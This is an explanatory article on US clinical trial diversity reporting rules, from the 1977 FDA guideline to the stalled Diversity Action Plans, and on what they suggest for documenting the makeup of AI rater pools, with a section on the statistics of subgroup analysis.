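# Clinical trial diversity reporting rules and the documentation of alignment annotators

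## Clinical trials, rater pools and why their makeup is reported

Clinical trial diversity reporting means stating how many participants in a medical study were women, how old they were, which racial and ethnic groups they belonged to and sometimes where they lived. Many US trials have had to report this since 1993. A trial tests a treatment on hundreds or thousands of people, and doctors then prescribe it to others who took no part. These other people are the trial's target population, to whom its result should apply. The reporting is meant to help readers judge how closely the participants resemble that population.

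Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) also depend on samples of people. They pay raters to judge a model's outputs, and use the judgments to train and test chatbots and other systems. (Many papers call raters "annotators" or "labelers".) The rater pool for a dataset, model or evaluation is everyone whose judgments went into it. A pool may have a few dozen people or many thousands, while the finished system may serve millions. Developers often say little about who the raters are. Medicine has three decades of experience with reporting who takes part in trials, and how much of it applies to AI depends on how closely raters resemble trial participants.

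### How a trial produces evidence

In a randomised trial, chance decides which participants receive the treatment under study and which receive a comparator, such as a placebo or the usual care. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration* (Hopewell, Chan and colleagues, 2025) explains why. (CONSORT is a 30-item checklist of what a trial report should contain, endorsed by many medical journals.) If doctors chose who got a new drug, they might pick healthier patients, knowingly or not, making the drug look better than it is. Random assignment removes that selection bias and tends to balance the groups, even on characteristics nobody measured. It also lets statisticians calculate how easily chance alone could produce a difference between the groups.

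People enter a trial because they live near a site, meet its eligibility criteria, hear about it and agree to join, so the participants are not a random sample of patients even if they are randomly assigned to treatments. Researchers therefore distinguish internal validity (whether the results are sound for the trial's own participants) from external validity (whether they apply to other people). Diversity reporting mainly concerns external validity. For example, a trial of men alone can have excellent internal validity and still leave a doctor unsure whether its results apply to women.

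A trial's sponsor is the company or institution responsible for it. A sponsor that wants to sell a drug in the United States must satisfy the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the federal regulator of medicines and medical devices. Before the first test in people, the sponsor submits animal data, manufacturing information and a written study plan called the protocol. The FDA then has 30 days to let the trial begin or put it on hold.

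*Step 3*, the FDA's public guide to clinical research, outlines the phases of testing. Phase 1 enrols 20 to 100 people to find a tolerable dose and identify acute side effects. Phase 2 enrols up to several hundred people with the disease to gather more safety data, but it is too small to show whether the drug helps. Phase 3 enrols 300 to 3,000 people over one to four years to test whether the drug benefits a specific population. Phase 3 trials are often pivotal trials, which supply the main evidence for approval. Phase 4 follows several thousand patients once the drug is on the market. Even a Phase 3 trial can include very few members of a given group, since 5 percent of 300 participants is 15 people.

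The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US public funder of medical research, has a different form of influence because it can attach conditions to its grants. Its National Library of Medicine maintains ClinicalTrials.gov, the public registry where sponsors register trials and must post results for many of them.

### The baseline table

Trial reports usually describe participants in a baseline table, which lists their characteristics at the start of the trial, with one column for each treatment group. CONSORT includes this table because the eligibility criteria show only who could have entered. Hopewell and colleagues reproduce a good example from a trial of exercise for people with rheumatoid arthritis. The usual-care group had 242 members with a mean age of 63.5, and the exercise group had 246 with a mean age of 61.3. Women made up 76 percent of each group. The table also lists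 clinical details, such as years since diagnosis (a median of ten in both groups) and current drug treatment.

Readers can compare the columns of such a table with each other to see whether chance produced similar groups, which is a check on the comparison between the groups. They can also compare both columns with the patients in a clinic to see how relevant the trial is to those patients, and diversity rules are meant to support this second use. In the arthritis trial, 98 percent of one group and 97 percent of the other were White, and only 13 of the 488 participants were listed under any other ethnic heading. The trial had six participants of Indian or Pakistani origin, so it offers almost no direct evidence on such patients.

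### From a rater's judgment to a model's behaviour

A language model first learns to predict text from a very large body of writing. It can then produce both helpful and harmful replies, and developers have no formula that separates the two, though people can recognise the difference. Lambert explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than writing a good one, so developers collect people's comparisons of answers.

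A developer usually contracts a data vendor to recruit and manage raters, and the two agree on written guidelines covering priorities and awkward cases. Lambert describes a small contract of about $500,000 that runs for six weeks, with data arriving weekly. The early batches are used largely for calibration, and the developer expects to discard more of them than of later ones. For each item, a rater sees a prompt and two or more responses and marks which is better, often on a five- or eight-point scale. Developers commonly reduce this rating to a choice of one response over the other, and the resulting records are called preference data.

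*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) divides the rest of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) into steps. Where several raters judged the same outputs, the developer combines their judgments, for example by majority vote. The developer then trains a reward model, a second model that learns from the preference data to score any output, usually with a formula (Bradley-Terry) that converts the difference between two outputs' scores into the probability that one is preferred. Finally, the developer adjusts the language model to produce outputs with higher scores. Newer methods such as direct preference optimisation skip the reward model and adjust the language model on the comparisons themselves. With either approach, judgments about a limited set of examples affect replies to prompts that no rater ever saw, and any leaning the raters share can spread to those replies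 too.

Other raters work on testing and give safety ratings, which are judgments of whether an output is harmful or breaks a policy. Anthropic reports in its September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 that it engages workers through outside platforms for preference selection, safety evaluation and adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour). The passage on these workers covers fair pay and safe working practices but does not describe who they are.

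Rater pools vary enormously in size. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports that OpenAI hired about 40 contractors for InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT, and chose them partly by a screening test. Those who produced training data agreed with one another on 72.6 percent of comparisons. OpenAI also recruited a separate set of raters who had produced no training data, to see whether the model suited people other than those who had trained it. This was a small test of external validity, although OpenAI had recruited both groups. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that roughly 50,000 people, vetted by outside vendors, had access to Anthropic's human feedback platforms between May 2025 and April 2026. AI systems now supply some of the feedback too, but developers of the leading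 models do not publish how much.

### What a rater stands for

A patient's own body shows whether a treatment works, and trial participants therefore stand in for future patients. A rater judges a piece of text, and what the judgment stands for depends on the developer's purpose. Coyne distinguishes three possibilities:

- **Extension.** Raters apply the designers' own views to cases that the designers have no time to decide. The best rater is whoever reproduces those views most faithfully.
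- **Evidence.** Raters supply information about a fact, such as whether a statement is true, or about community opinion, such as whether most people would find a joke offensive. Facts call for expertise. Opinion calls for a representative pool, or for people who know the community well.
- **Authority.** Raters help to decide, on behalf of the public, how a system should behave. Their standing to do so rests on being a random or representative selection of that public, and on the developer's agreement to be bound by them.

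How much a demographic table matters depends heavily on the raters' role. For a pool that estimates public opinion or exercises authority, demographics are close to the most important fact. For a pool that checks medical claims, the raters' qualifications matter more than their ages. Where raters extend company policy, the most informative details are the written guidelines and how often raters matched the designers' answers, though a rater's background might still explain some of the disagreements. Coyne finds that work on RLHF generally mixes these roles without defending or even distinguishing them. If a developer published its raters' ages and countries without saying what it wanted from them, readers couldn't tell whether the pool was a good one.

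### Four duties that are easy to confuse

Discussions of trial diversity often treat several different obligations as one. The table separates them and gives the nearest equivalent for raters.

| Duty | In a clinical trial | For a rater pool |
|---|---|---|
| Composition reporting | State how many participants belong to each group | State how many raters belong to each group |
| Subgroup analysis | State the treatment's effect for each group, or test whether it differs | State the ratings for each group, or test whether they differ |
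| Enrolment goal | Set a target in advance for participants from each group | Set a target in advance for raters from each group |
| Binding inclusion condition | Make money, approval or publication depend on who takes part | Make purchase or release depend on who did the rating |

Reporting composition is the easiest of these, and its main use is to show who is missing, which requires a comparison. Hlávka (2022), in *Key Trends in Demographic Diversity in Clinical Trials*, cites a study of 495 cancer trials in which elderly people made up 32 percent of participants. They made up 61 percent of US patients with new cancers. The journal *Trials* has made comparison part of its rules. *Who is in your trial?* (Treweek, Dawson and colleagues, 2025) announced that from January 2026 authors must state whom they expect to enrol, by age, sex, gender, ethnicity, socioeconomic status and location, and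 later report the actual figures beside the expected ones. AI developers would find the expected figures harder to provide. Cancer registries count cancer patients, but there is no similar register of a general-purpose chatbot's users, let alone of the other people its answers affect.

Subgroup analysis is meant to show how a treatment worked for each group in a trial, which participation figures alone cannot show. Treweek and colleagues give the example of a UK trial that aims to reduce deaths in pregnancy and childbirth. Such deaths are more common among older women, poorer women and especially Black women. An intervention that helped on average but failed these women would widen the gap, and a baseline table with many Black participants could not rule that out. The analysis needs enough people in each group. A researcher who checks many groups will eventually find a difference by chance,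 so under CONSORT, authors should separate the analyses they planned from those they thought of afterwards. With raters, the developer must also be able to link each judgment to the background of the person who made it.

Unlike a table compiled at the end of a trial, an enrolment goal can change who takes part in that trial, because it takes effect while the sponsor can still open a clinic in another town or translate its forms. However, a goal alone carries no penalty for missing it, and a sponsor that meets it may still not publish results by group.

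Binding conditions have the most force because the body that enforces them can withhold something the sponsor wants. The FDA can withhold approval, the NIH can withhold grants and a journal can refuse to publish. The leading US example is the 1993 law that directed the NIH to set guidelines for including women and minorities in research. Binding conditions are also the most burdensome, since they can delay or stop a study. For a rater pool, the closest counterpart to these enforcing bodies may be a large customer or a regulator with power over a model's release.

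Separating the duties also makes it possible to judge a rule fairly. A reporting rule that produces complete tables has succeeded even if enrolment stays the same, though its supporters may have hoped for more.

### From disclosure to outcome

Reporting the makeup of a trial or rater pool helps only if someone collects the data, someone publishes them, other people read them, those people act, and the action makes the result better. If each of these five steps happened 80% of the time, independently of the others, all five would happen only about a third of the time.

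Demographic data may never be collected. The federal rule for ClinicalTrials.gov requires race and ethnicity only "if collected under the protocol", as Hlávka notes, so a sponsor that never asked has nothing to post. Treweek and colleagues illustrate their new table with a Scottish trial on preventing breast cancer. The table's expected column calls for at least 10 percent of participants from rural areas, but the trial had not recorded who lived in one. Raters may also decline to answer. For *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), OpenAI ran an optional, anonymous survey of its raters and published the answers of 21 of them, who were more likely to be White and American. Anonymity probably encouraged honest replies, but it also meant that raters' backgrounds could not be matched to their judgments, as subgroup analysis would have required.

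Publication is a separate problem. Lambert considers the collection of preference data one of the most opaque parts of the process, and as of 2026 he knows of no open model released with both its full human preference data and the methods used to collect them. Trial data, by contrast, have established outlets in journals and the registry.

Published figures are useful only if people read them. In medicine, the readers include doctors, the committees that write treatment guidelines, and researchers who pool trials in systematic reviews. *PRO EDI* gives reviewers a standard table for recording who took part in each trial they include, which makes the makeup of participants harder to overlook. A rater table would likely have fewer and more specialised readers: companies that buy or reuse a dataset, academic researchers, and outside evaluators of AI systems.

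Readers may act on the reported figures, as when a guideline committee limits a recommendation to the ages that a trial covered. The sponsor or developer may also change its recruitment beforehand because it believes someone might look at the figures, even if hardly anyone does.

Even prompt, well-meant action can fail to help. A doctor might respond to a trial that included few people like the patient by withholding the drug, which leaves the patient worse off if it would have worked. Similarly, a developer might recruit more raters from a neglected group but settle every disagreement by majority vote. If the new raters were still a minority on each item, their dissent could be lost before training began, and the model would behave much as before even though the documentation showed a more diverse pool.

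## What US rules require of trials, 1977 to 2026

In 1977 the FDA recommended that drug companies exclude women who could become pregnant from the early phases of trials, except when the disease was life-threatening. The Institute of Medicine's *Women's Participation in Clinical Studies* (1994) links this guideline to two drugs that had harmed children before birth. Thalidomide, a sedative that many women took for nausea in pregnancy, had caused severe deformities in about 8,000 children by 1962. Doctors in the 1940s and 1950s prescribed diethylstilbestrol (DES), a synthetic hormone, to prevent miscarriage, and some daughters of the women who took it later developed a rare vaginal cancer. Both disasters made people wary of testing drugs on women of childbearing age, although neither came from women taking part in research. The DES lawsuits also gave companies a financial reason to exclude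 these women.

The guideline was advisory and required no reporting. It still mattered because sponsors choose a drug's dose in the early phases, and a dose chosen without data from women may not suit them.

### The NIH's requests and the 1990 audit

In 1985 a US Public Health Service task force concluded that a lack of research on women's health had compromised the care women received. The NIH responded in October 1986 with a policy urging grant applicants to include women, and restated the policy in January 1987. Applicants who left women out were supposed to give a clear reason, and researchers were supposed to look for differences between the sexes. A similar policy for minorities followed in September 1987.

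The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audited federal agencies for Congress, reviewed how the NIH had carried out this policy. Nadel (1990), in *Problems in Implementing Policy on Women in Study Populations*, told a House subcommittee that the NIH had made little progress. The booklet that most grant applicants used did not mention the policy, and the NIH did not plan to revise it until April 1991. Of about 50 recent applications, a fifth gave no information on participants' sex, and over a third said both sexes would be included but did not give proportions.

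The way the NIH scored applications weakened the policy further. Outside experts gave each proposal a priority score, the most important factor in whether it was funded. The office that handled most applications told these experts to leave the inclusion of women out of the score. They were to raise any problem in an administrative note, where they also put concerns about the care of laboratory animals. The NIH's heart institute, by contrast, counted inclusion as part of scientific merit.

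Nadel's main example was a heart institute study of 22,000 male doctors, which found that an aspirin every other day reduced heart attacks. Officials said they had left women out because including them would have cost more. As a result, nobody knew whether the treatment would help women, harm them or have no effect. The GAO also could not tell whether the policy had changed who took part in studies, because the NIH had no central record of participants. When the NIH issued a new policy after the audit, The Scientist's *Notebook* counted it as the fifth such appeal to researchers in four years.

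Congress then turned to legislation. The table sets out the main duties it and the two agencies have created since.

| Rule | Who is bound | What they must do | Who receives the information | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH Revitalization Act (1993) | The NIH, and through it anyone seeking its money for clinical research | Include women and minorities; design trials to allow a "valid analysis" by group | The NIH | The NIH may not approve a proposal that lacks a plan to comply |
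| FDA Demographic Rule (1998) | Sponsors testing a new drug or applying to sell one | Count participants by age, sex and race; present safety and effectiveness by the same groups | The FDA | The FDA can refuse to accept the application for review |
| FDA Amendments Act (2007) and Final Rule (2017) | Those responsible for most trials of FDA-regulated products after Phase 1 | Post results and baseline characteristics, with race and ethnicity if collected | The public, through ClinicalTrials.gov | Fines; loss of remaining grant money |
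| Section 907 (2012) | The FDA | Report on demographic data in companies' applications; publish an action plan | Congress and the public | None |
| NIH amendment (2017) | Recipients of NIH money for Phase 3 trials of FDA-regulated products | Post results by sex and by race or ethnicity | The public, through ClinicalTrials.gov | The NIH considers compliance when awarding future grants |
| Food and Drug Omnibus Reform Act (2022) | Sponsors of pivotal trials, once final FDA guidance exists | Submit a Diversity Action Plan | The FDA | None specified for missing a goal |

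### The 1993 law and "valid analysis"

The 1993 law, now the U.S. Code's *Inclusion of women and minorities in clinical research*, requires the director of the NIH to ensure that women and minorities are included in clinical research that the NIH conducts or supports. For women, the duty applies to "each project". The wording for minorities omits that phrase, which leaves room to read it as a duty across the NIH's research as a whole. Since fiscal year 1995 the law has barred the NIH from approving any proposal that does not specify how the research will comply, which makes inclusion a binding condition before the research begins.

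The law allows exceptions where including a group would be inappropriate for the participants' health or for the purpose of the research, and lets the director designate other exceptions. A clinical trial may also leave out a group if substantial data show that the treatment's effects do not differ significantly for its members. Cost never justifies leaving a group out of a clinical trial, so the justification for the all-male aspirin study would now fail. In other clinical research, cost can be considered only if data of comparable quality are available from another source.

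The law also covers analysis. Trials must be designed so as to allow a "valid analysis" of whether the treatment affects women or minorities differently from other participants. A reader might take this to mean that each group must be large enough to reveal a difference if one exists. Statisticians call a trial's chance of detecting a real effect its power, and power depends heavily on the number of participants. However, NIH's *Amendment* (2017) defines a valid analysis as an unbiased one, which gives the right answer on average, and adds that it "does not need to have a high statistical power". It has three main requirements:

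- an unbiased process, such as randomisation, assigns people from each group to the treatments;
- researchers assess outcomes without bias;
- they use unbiased statistical methods to estimate and compare the effects.

A subgroup can pass this test and still be too small to provide much information. Suppose a trial of 600 people includes 30 Black participants, 15 on the drug and 15 on a placebo. The comparison between these two groups is unbiased, but one patient's recovery changes a group's recovery rate by almost seven percentage points. The trial could easily miss a real difference or suggest a false one.

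If earlier research strongly suggests that groups respond differently, NIH policy requires a Phase 3 trial large enough to answer the question for each group. Where the evidence is unclear, the unbiased analysis is enough. This keeps trials affordable, and small unbiased results from several trials can later be combined. But a group nobody has studied may remain poorly understood, because there is no earlier evidence to trigger the stronger requirement. In 2016, Congress told the NIH to clarify when studies should be designed to detect differences between groups, including where no prior studies had shown one.

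The same 2016 law improved the NIH's own reporting. The advisory councils of its institutes used to describe their compliance every two years. They now report every three years, but must give the number and proportion of women and of minority participants by research area, condition or disease. They must also account for studies of a single sex, race or ethnicity. Otherwise, a few large studies of women alone could make the totals look balanced even if women were scarce elsewhere.

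### The FDA's 1998 Demographic Rule

The NIH's conditions apply only to research it conducts or supports, and companies pay for many drug trials themselves. The FDA regulates those trials, and in a July 1993 guideline it asked sponsors to enrol a full range of patients and analyse results by sex. According to the trade magazine Applied Clinical Trials, this guideline officially ended the 1977 policy. The FDA also announced that year that it could refuse to accept applications that did not adequately evaluate a drug in relevant groups.

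Persuasion again had limited effect. FDA's *Investigational New Drug Applications and New Drug Applications* (1998), the text of the Demographic Rule, reports that in about half of the cases examined, companies had not consistently analysed their data for differences between groups. Companies often did not check whether women responded differently from men, even when they had enrolled enough women. FDA reviews in 1983 and 1989 had found that the share of women in trials generally matched their share of patients with the disease. A GAO study of drugs approved from 1988 to 1991 likewise found sizeable numbers of women, though mostly in the later phases.

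The rule took effect on 10 August 1998. A sponsor testing a drug must send the FDA an annual count of the people enrolled so far in each study, by age group, sex and race. The count is meant to reveal underrepresented groups while there is still time to recruit more people from them. A company applying to sell a drug must later present its safety and effectiveness data by the same groups and identify any group that needs a different dose. Companies should add other groups where appropriate, such as patients with kidney failure.

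The FDA deliberately left a large gap in the rule. It covers "only … the presentation of data already collected", so sponsors do not have to collect more data, run another study or enrol a minimum number from any group. One critic called the proposal "relatively meaningless" because it would do nothing about a sponsor that had collected no relevant data. Another called it an empty gesture that would not fix the lack of knowledge about how drugs affect women. The FDA replied that these critics had misunderstood the rule's scope, and that other guidelines covered whom to enrol. Other guidelines did cover enrolment, but they were not binding.

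Another critic feared that checking so many groups would produce false alarms. The FDA answered that sponsors didn't need to run formal statistical tests routinely. They should look for differences large enough to matter to patients, and could simply display the small ones expected by chance.

This rule required little work from sponsors. The FDA estimated that the annual count would take a company eight hours and an academic or government sponsor two. Presenting results by group would take 40 hours for each application that did not already include them. The agency put the total at 8,128 hours a year across all sponsors.

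HHS's *Women and Minorities Guidance Requirements* (2025), a summary by the FDA's parent department, confirms that the FDA may refuse to accept an application that does not analyse safety and effectiveness appropriately by sex. Refusal could be a severe penalty, because a company cannot sell a new drug until the FDA has reviewed its application. The FDA hoped that a clear rule would make refusals less likely.

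Neither part of the rule covers medical devices, for which the FDA relies on recommendations. The rule also lets sponsors choose the racial categories, though the FDA advised them to let participants identify their own race. A separate regulation in 2000 allows the FDA to stop a trial for a life-threatening disease that affects both sexes if the trial excludes men or women only because the drug might harm their fertility or future children. This nearly reverses the 1977 advice, at least for these diseases.

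### From the FDA's files to a public registry

The 1998 rule gave the FDA information but created no public record of who had taken part in trials. The FDA Amendments Act of 2007 began to create one by requiring sponsors to post results on ClinicalTrials.gov, where a results database opened in 2008. According to Hlávka, sponsors must report how participants moved through the trial, their baseline characteristics, the outcomes with their statistical analysis and, since September 2009, harmful events. The requirement generally applies to a trial of an FDA-regulated drug or device if the trial has a US site, operates under FDA permission, or tests a product made in the United States for export, regardless of who funds it.

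The law set fines of up to $10,000 a day for violations not corrected after notice, and it lets federal agencies withhold the rest of a grant. But the FDA often begins with a warning, as it did in March 2026, when it contacted more than 2,200 sponsors and investigators about results that appeared to be missing.

The detailed regulations known as the Final Rule, which took effect in January 2017, require a summary of participants' age and sex, but require race and ethnicity only "if collected under the protocol". The 1998 rule had the same limit. Missing data can't be added later, because the registry receives only what the trial recorded. A rule that required sponsors to collect the information, while allowing any participant to decline to answer, would avoid this.

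Timing also limits the registry's usefulness. Sponsors must register a trial within 21 days of enrolling the first participant, but results are generally due a year after the trial finishes collecting data on its main outcome. For a product still awaiting approval, the sponsor can delay reporting results for up to two more years. A public table of participants can therefore appear long after it is too late to change the trial's recruitment.

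Between these two steps, Congress passed the Food and Drug Administration Safety and Innovation Act of 2012. Section 907 required the FDA to report on how well companies' applications covered different demographic groups, and then to publish a plan for improvement. The FDA published the report in 2013 and the plan in 2014. It also created Drug Trials Snapshots, web pages that describe the people in the trials behind newly approved drugs and say whether benefits or side effects differed by sex, race or age. Hlávka used the Snapshots to study 290 approvals from 2014 to May 2021. The Snapshots spare readers from finding and combining the separate trials behind each approval, but they put no new duty on sponsors.

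The NIH amendment of 2017 added a requirement to make subgroup analyses public. It covers new competitive awards made on or after 13 December 2017, and older projects only when researchers compete for a renewal. When researchers register a Phase 3 trial, they must specify outcomes by sex and by race or ethnicity, where prior evidence makes this necessary. They must later post the results of the valid analysis for those groups. If they don't, the NIH must consider the failure "as appropriate" in future funding decisions, which lets the agency decide how much weight to give it.

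The posting duty does not cover all the trials that need a valid analysis. The NIH's definition of a Phase 3 trial includes tests of behavioural treatments, but the posting rule applies only to trials that also fall under the registry law, generally those of FDA-regulated products. For example, a large NIH-funded trial of an exercise programme would have to include women and minorities and compare the effects between groups, but the amendment would not require it to post the comparison. A company testing an arthritis drug with its own money would not have to meet the NIH's inclusion condition, but it would have to send the FDA annual counts, present results by group in its application and post its participants' characteristics.

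### What a Diversity Action Plan would contain

None of these rules requires a company to set an enrolment goal. The FDA moved towards goals in April 2022, when it issued draft guidance asking sponsors for plans to enrol more people from underrepresented racial and ethnic groups. That December, Congress required such plans by law in the Food and Drug Omnibus Reform Act (FDORA) and broadened them to cover sex and age.

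FDORA requires the sponsor's plan to state enrolment goals, the reasons for them and how the sponsor will meet them. For a drug, the sponsor must submit the plan no later than the protocol for the Phase 3 or other pivotal trial. High-risk device studies need FDA permission to begin, and the sponsor submits the plan with that request. For some lower-risk devices, the FDA would first receive the plan with the application to sell the product, too late to change who took part.

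The FDA's draft guidance *Diversity Action Plans to Improve Enrollment of Participants from Underrepresented Populations* (June 2024) explains how to set enrollment goals. Sponsors would generally start from how common the disease is in each US group. If figures were missing for a subtype, they could use the makeup of all patients with the broader disease. The FDA's example is a genetic subtype of bile duct cancer. For a preventive vaccine, or a condition with few data on who has it, census figures might be enough.

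Goals would not always have to match these proportions. A sponsor might need to enrol extra members of a group to find out whether they responded differently, or balance its enrolment across several trials. In an international trial, the goals would cover all participants, not just those in the United States.

The plan would normally be no more than ten pages long. It would also describe practical steps such as paying for transport, offering flexible hours, dropping unnecessary exclusions and choosing clinics that serve varied populations. Sponsors would report their progress each year and, if they were falling short, explain why and what they would do about it. An application to sell the product would state whether the trial had met its goals.

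Most of this information would stay between the sponsor and the FDA. The draft encourages but does not require sponsors to post their goals online. The FDA must publish an annual report that combines the plans it has received and states whether trials met their goals. Bloomberg Law's *Diversity in Clinical Trials at FDA Gets a Boost From New Law* gives 2024 as the first year for these reports. The combined figures would show how sponsors were doing overall, but would not let a doctor see which trial missed its goals.

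The FDA could waive the requirement for a plan if the pattern of disease made a waiver necessary, if following a plan would be impractical, or if a waiver was needed to protect public health in an emergency, but it expected to do so rarely. Even a sponsor studying a disease whose patients were nearly all of one sex or race would generally have to submit a plan and explain why.

How the FDA would treat a sponsor that missed its goals is much less clear, as the law firm Reed Smith noted after reading the draft. Citeline's *Clinical Trial Diversity Action Plan Waivers Will Be 'Very Rare'* had earlier reported that sponsors that did not follow a plan could expect an advisory committee hearing or a commitment to do further research after approval. Either could take a company time and money, but neither would prevent approval. Most of the draft would remain advice even after the FDA finalised it.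 Only the statute and the draft's instructions on the form and manner of submission would bind sponsors.

### Why the plans have never been compulsory

FDORA's requirement to submit a plan applies only to trials that start enrolling more than 180 days after the FDA publishes final guidance. Congress presumably wanted to give sponsors time to prepare, but the requirement will never take effect if the FDA doesn't finish the guidance. No sponsor has yet had to submit a plan under the law.

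*FDA misses congressional deadline to update clinical trial diversity guidance* (Schneider, 2024) reported in February 2024 that the agency was already several weeks late with the draft guidance. The FDA released the draft in June 2024 and allowed 90 days for comments. FDORA gave it nine months after the comment period to publish a final version, which was therefore due around June 2025. If the FDA had published it on 30 June, plans would have been compulsory for trials that began enrolling after 27 December 2025.

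On 20 January 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to end diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) programmes, including "equity action plans". Within three days the FDA had removed the draft from its guidance database, according to DiAngelo's (2025) report for the regulatory news service AgencyIQ, *FDA pulls diversity action plan guidance, other diversity programs after executive order*. The agency made no announcement, and the copy in the official comment file was not marked as withdrawn. DiAngelo noted that the statute remained in place, but that the FDA had no authority to require plans without final guidance.

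The draft soon returned because of a lawsuit. Doctors for America, an advocacy group, had sued after the FDA and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention took down health information pages that doctors used. *FDA begins restoring some documents following court order* (DiAngelo, 2025) reports that on 11 February Judge John Bates found that the removals had violated federal laws on administrative procedure and public information. He issued a temporary order to restore the pages, and the FDA put the draft back the next day. The ruling concerned how the agencies had removed the material and did not require the FDA to finalise the draft. The June deadline passed without a final version.

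Later accounts disagree about whether the draft is still online. Newberger, Koblitz and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Riders on the Storm Part 1*, a June post on a law firm's blog, that the FDA had not restored it. A month later, AJMC's *Why Cutting Trial Red Tape Won't Fix Clinical Trial Design* (2026) said that the page was back with a disclaimer. The accounts probably differ because the page was online but the document it linked to was not. In May 2026, The Front Room's *Diversity Action Plans to Improve Enrollment of Participants from Underrepresented Populations*, an entry in an online library of trial regulations, recorded that the page was live but the link to the PDF returned an error. The FDA page was still online in early September 2026. It labelled the document a draft that was "not for implementation", and carried a notice saying that a court had ordered the page restored and that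 the administration rejected it.

The FDA did issue final guidance on a related subject on 15 December 2025, according to Gibson Dunn's *DEI Task Force Update* (2025). That guidance, *Enhancing Participation in Clinical Trials* (2025), recommends ways to enrol people who resemble the patients likely to take a drug, including in sex, race, ethnicity, age and place of residence. It also covers characteristics such as disability, weight and other illnesses. King & Spalding's *FDA Issues New Guidance for Enhancing Participation in Drug Clinical Trials* (2025) notes that the text no longer refers to diversity, although much of its advice on recruiting women and minorities remains.

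This guidance did not start the 180-day clock. It revises a November 2020 document that the FDA wrote in response to a different law, passed in 2017, and it does not require Diversity Action Plans or cover devices. King & Spalding also criticise it for not explaining how the FDA will distinguish a meaningful difference between groups from one produced by chance. Critics of the Demographic Rule raised much the same problem in the 1990s.

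Some members of Congress still want the plans to go ahead. In May 2026 the Republican-majority House Appropriations Committee sent the House a report to accompany the FDA's funding bill for the next fiscal year. According to Newberger and colleagues, the report directs the agency to continue implementing the law on Diversity Action Plans and to issue guidance on overcoming barriers to trial participation in rural and underserved areas. The House passed the bill on 4 June. Agencies usually try to follow such reports because Congress controls their budgets, but the reports are not legally binding, and this one cannot replace final guidance.

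Newberger and colleagues note that some sponsors have continued to submit plans voluntarily. The FDA could still make the plans mandatory under the existing statute by publishing final guidance, but any trial that started enrolling within 180 days after publication would remain exempt.

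## What a sample can show about a group

A trial could meet every goal in a Diversity Action Plan and still show little about whether the treatment works differently for the groups it enrolled. Detecting such a difference takes many more people than detecting that the treatment works at all, especially if one of the groups is small.

### Why differences between groups are hard to detect

Suppose a trial gives a drug to half of its N participants and a placebo to the other half, then compares the two groups' average scores on a measure of health. The scores have a standard deviation of σ, which describes how widely patients vary. Each average comes from N/2 people, so it has a variance of 2σ²/N, a measure of how far chance is likely to push it from the true value. The drug's estimated effect is one average minus the other. Subtracting independent estimates adds their variances, so the estimated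 effect has a variance of 4σ²/N.

Now take a group that makes up a share p of the participants. The drug's effect in that group rests on only pN people, and its variance is 4σ²/(pN). Among everyone else, the variance is 4σ²/((1 − p)N). The difference between these two effects is called an interaction, and its variance is again the sum:

4σ²/(pN) + 4σ²/((1 − p)N) = 4σ²/(p(1 − p)N)

This is 1/(p(1 − p)) times the variance of the overall effect. Variance is inversely proportional to the number of participants, so detecting an interaction as large as the overall effect takes 1/(p(1 − p)) times as many people. *Impact of misspecifying the distribution of a prognostic factor on power* (Reichmann, LaValley and colleagues, 2013) derives the same variance and calculates the sample sizes. In its example, the standard deviation is 10 points, and the trial should have 80 percent power, meaning an 80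 percent chance of detecting an interaction of 5 points. Detecting an overall effect of 5 points would take about 128 people.

| Group's share of participants | Multiple, 1/(p(1 − p)) | Participants needed to detect the interaction |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4.0 | 512 |
| 30% | 4.8 | 608 |
| 20% | 6.3 | 798 |
| 10% | 11.1 | 1,418 |

Few trials are this large relative to the effect they study. Brookes, Whitely and colleagues (2004) found in *Subgroup analyses in randomized trials* that a trial with 80 percent power for its overall effect has only 29 percent power for an equally large interaction between two halves of its participants. When one group is a tenth of the participants, the formula gives about 13 percent. Real interactions are often smaller than the overall effect, and halving the interaction quadruples the number of people needed. *Subgroup analyses in randomised controlled trials*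 (Brookes, Whitley and colleagues, 2001) estimated that a trial must be at least 100 times larger to detect an interaction less than a fifth the size of the overall effect.

A sponsor can reduce the number of participants it needs by enrolling more of the small group than its share of patients. In the table, raising the group from a tenth of participants to half cuts the trial from 1,418 people to 512. Enrolment in proportion to the patient population, which diversity goals usually aim for, is therefore an inefficient way to learn whether a small group responds differently. But Reichmann and colleagues note that a trial filling a quota may have to turn away other volunteers and take longer, and that its overall result may apply less well to patients in general. If the sponsor planned for the group to be a tenth of participants and enrolled only a twentieth, then by their formula, power would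 fall from 80 percent to about 54.

### False alarms and false reassurance

Researchers usually call a result statistically significant if chance alone would produce one at least that extreme less than 5 percent of the time. If no group truly differs, ten independent tests have a 40 percent chance of producing at least one significant difference (1 − 0.95¹⁰), and twenty have a 64 percent chance.

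The ISIS-2 researchers, who tested aspirin in more than 17,000 heart attack patients, demonstrated the problem by dividing the patients by astrological sign. *Current misconception 3* reports that 804 patients on aspirin died within a month, against 1,016 on placebo. It also reports 150 deaths on aspirin and 147 on placebo among patients born under Libra or Gemini, which made aspirin seem useless for them, while among Capricorns it seemed to halve the death rate. Doctors would not withhold aspirin because of a patient's star sign, but the same pattern between two ethnic groups might have looked believable.

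Testing each group separately makes readers more likely to see a difference between groups where none exists. Suppose a drug works equally well in men and women, each sex makes up half of a trial, and the trial has 80 percent power overall. A test within one sex then has only about 51 percent power. Around half of such trials would find a significant benefit in one sex but not the other, and a careless reader would conclude that the drug works only in the sex that showed the benefit. Brookes and colleagues simulated trials with no true difference between groups and found that separate tests wrongly suggested a difference in 7 to 66 percent of cases, compared with 5 percent for a formal test of the interaction.

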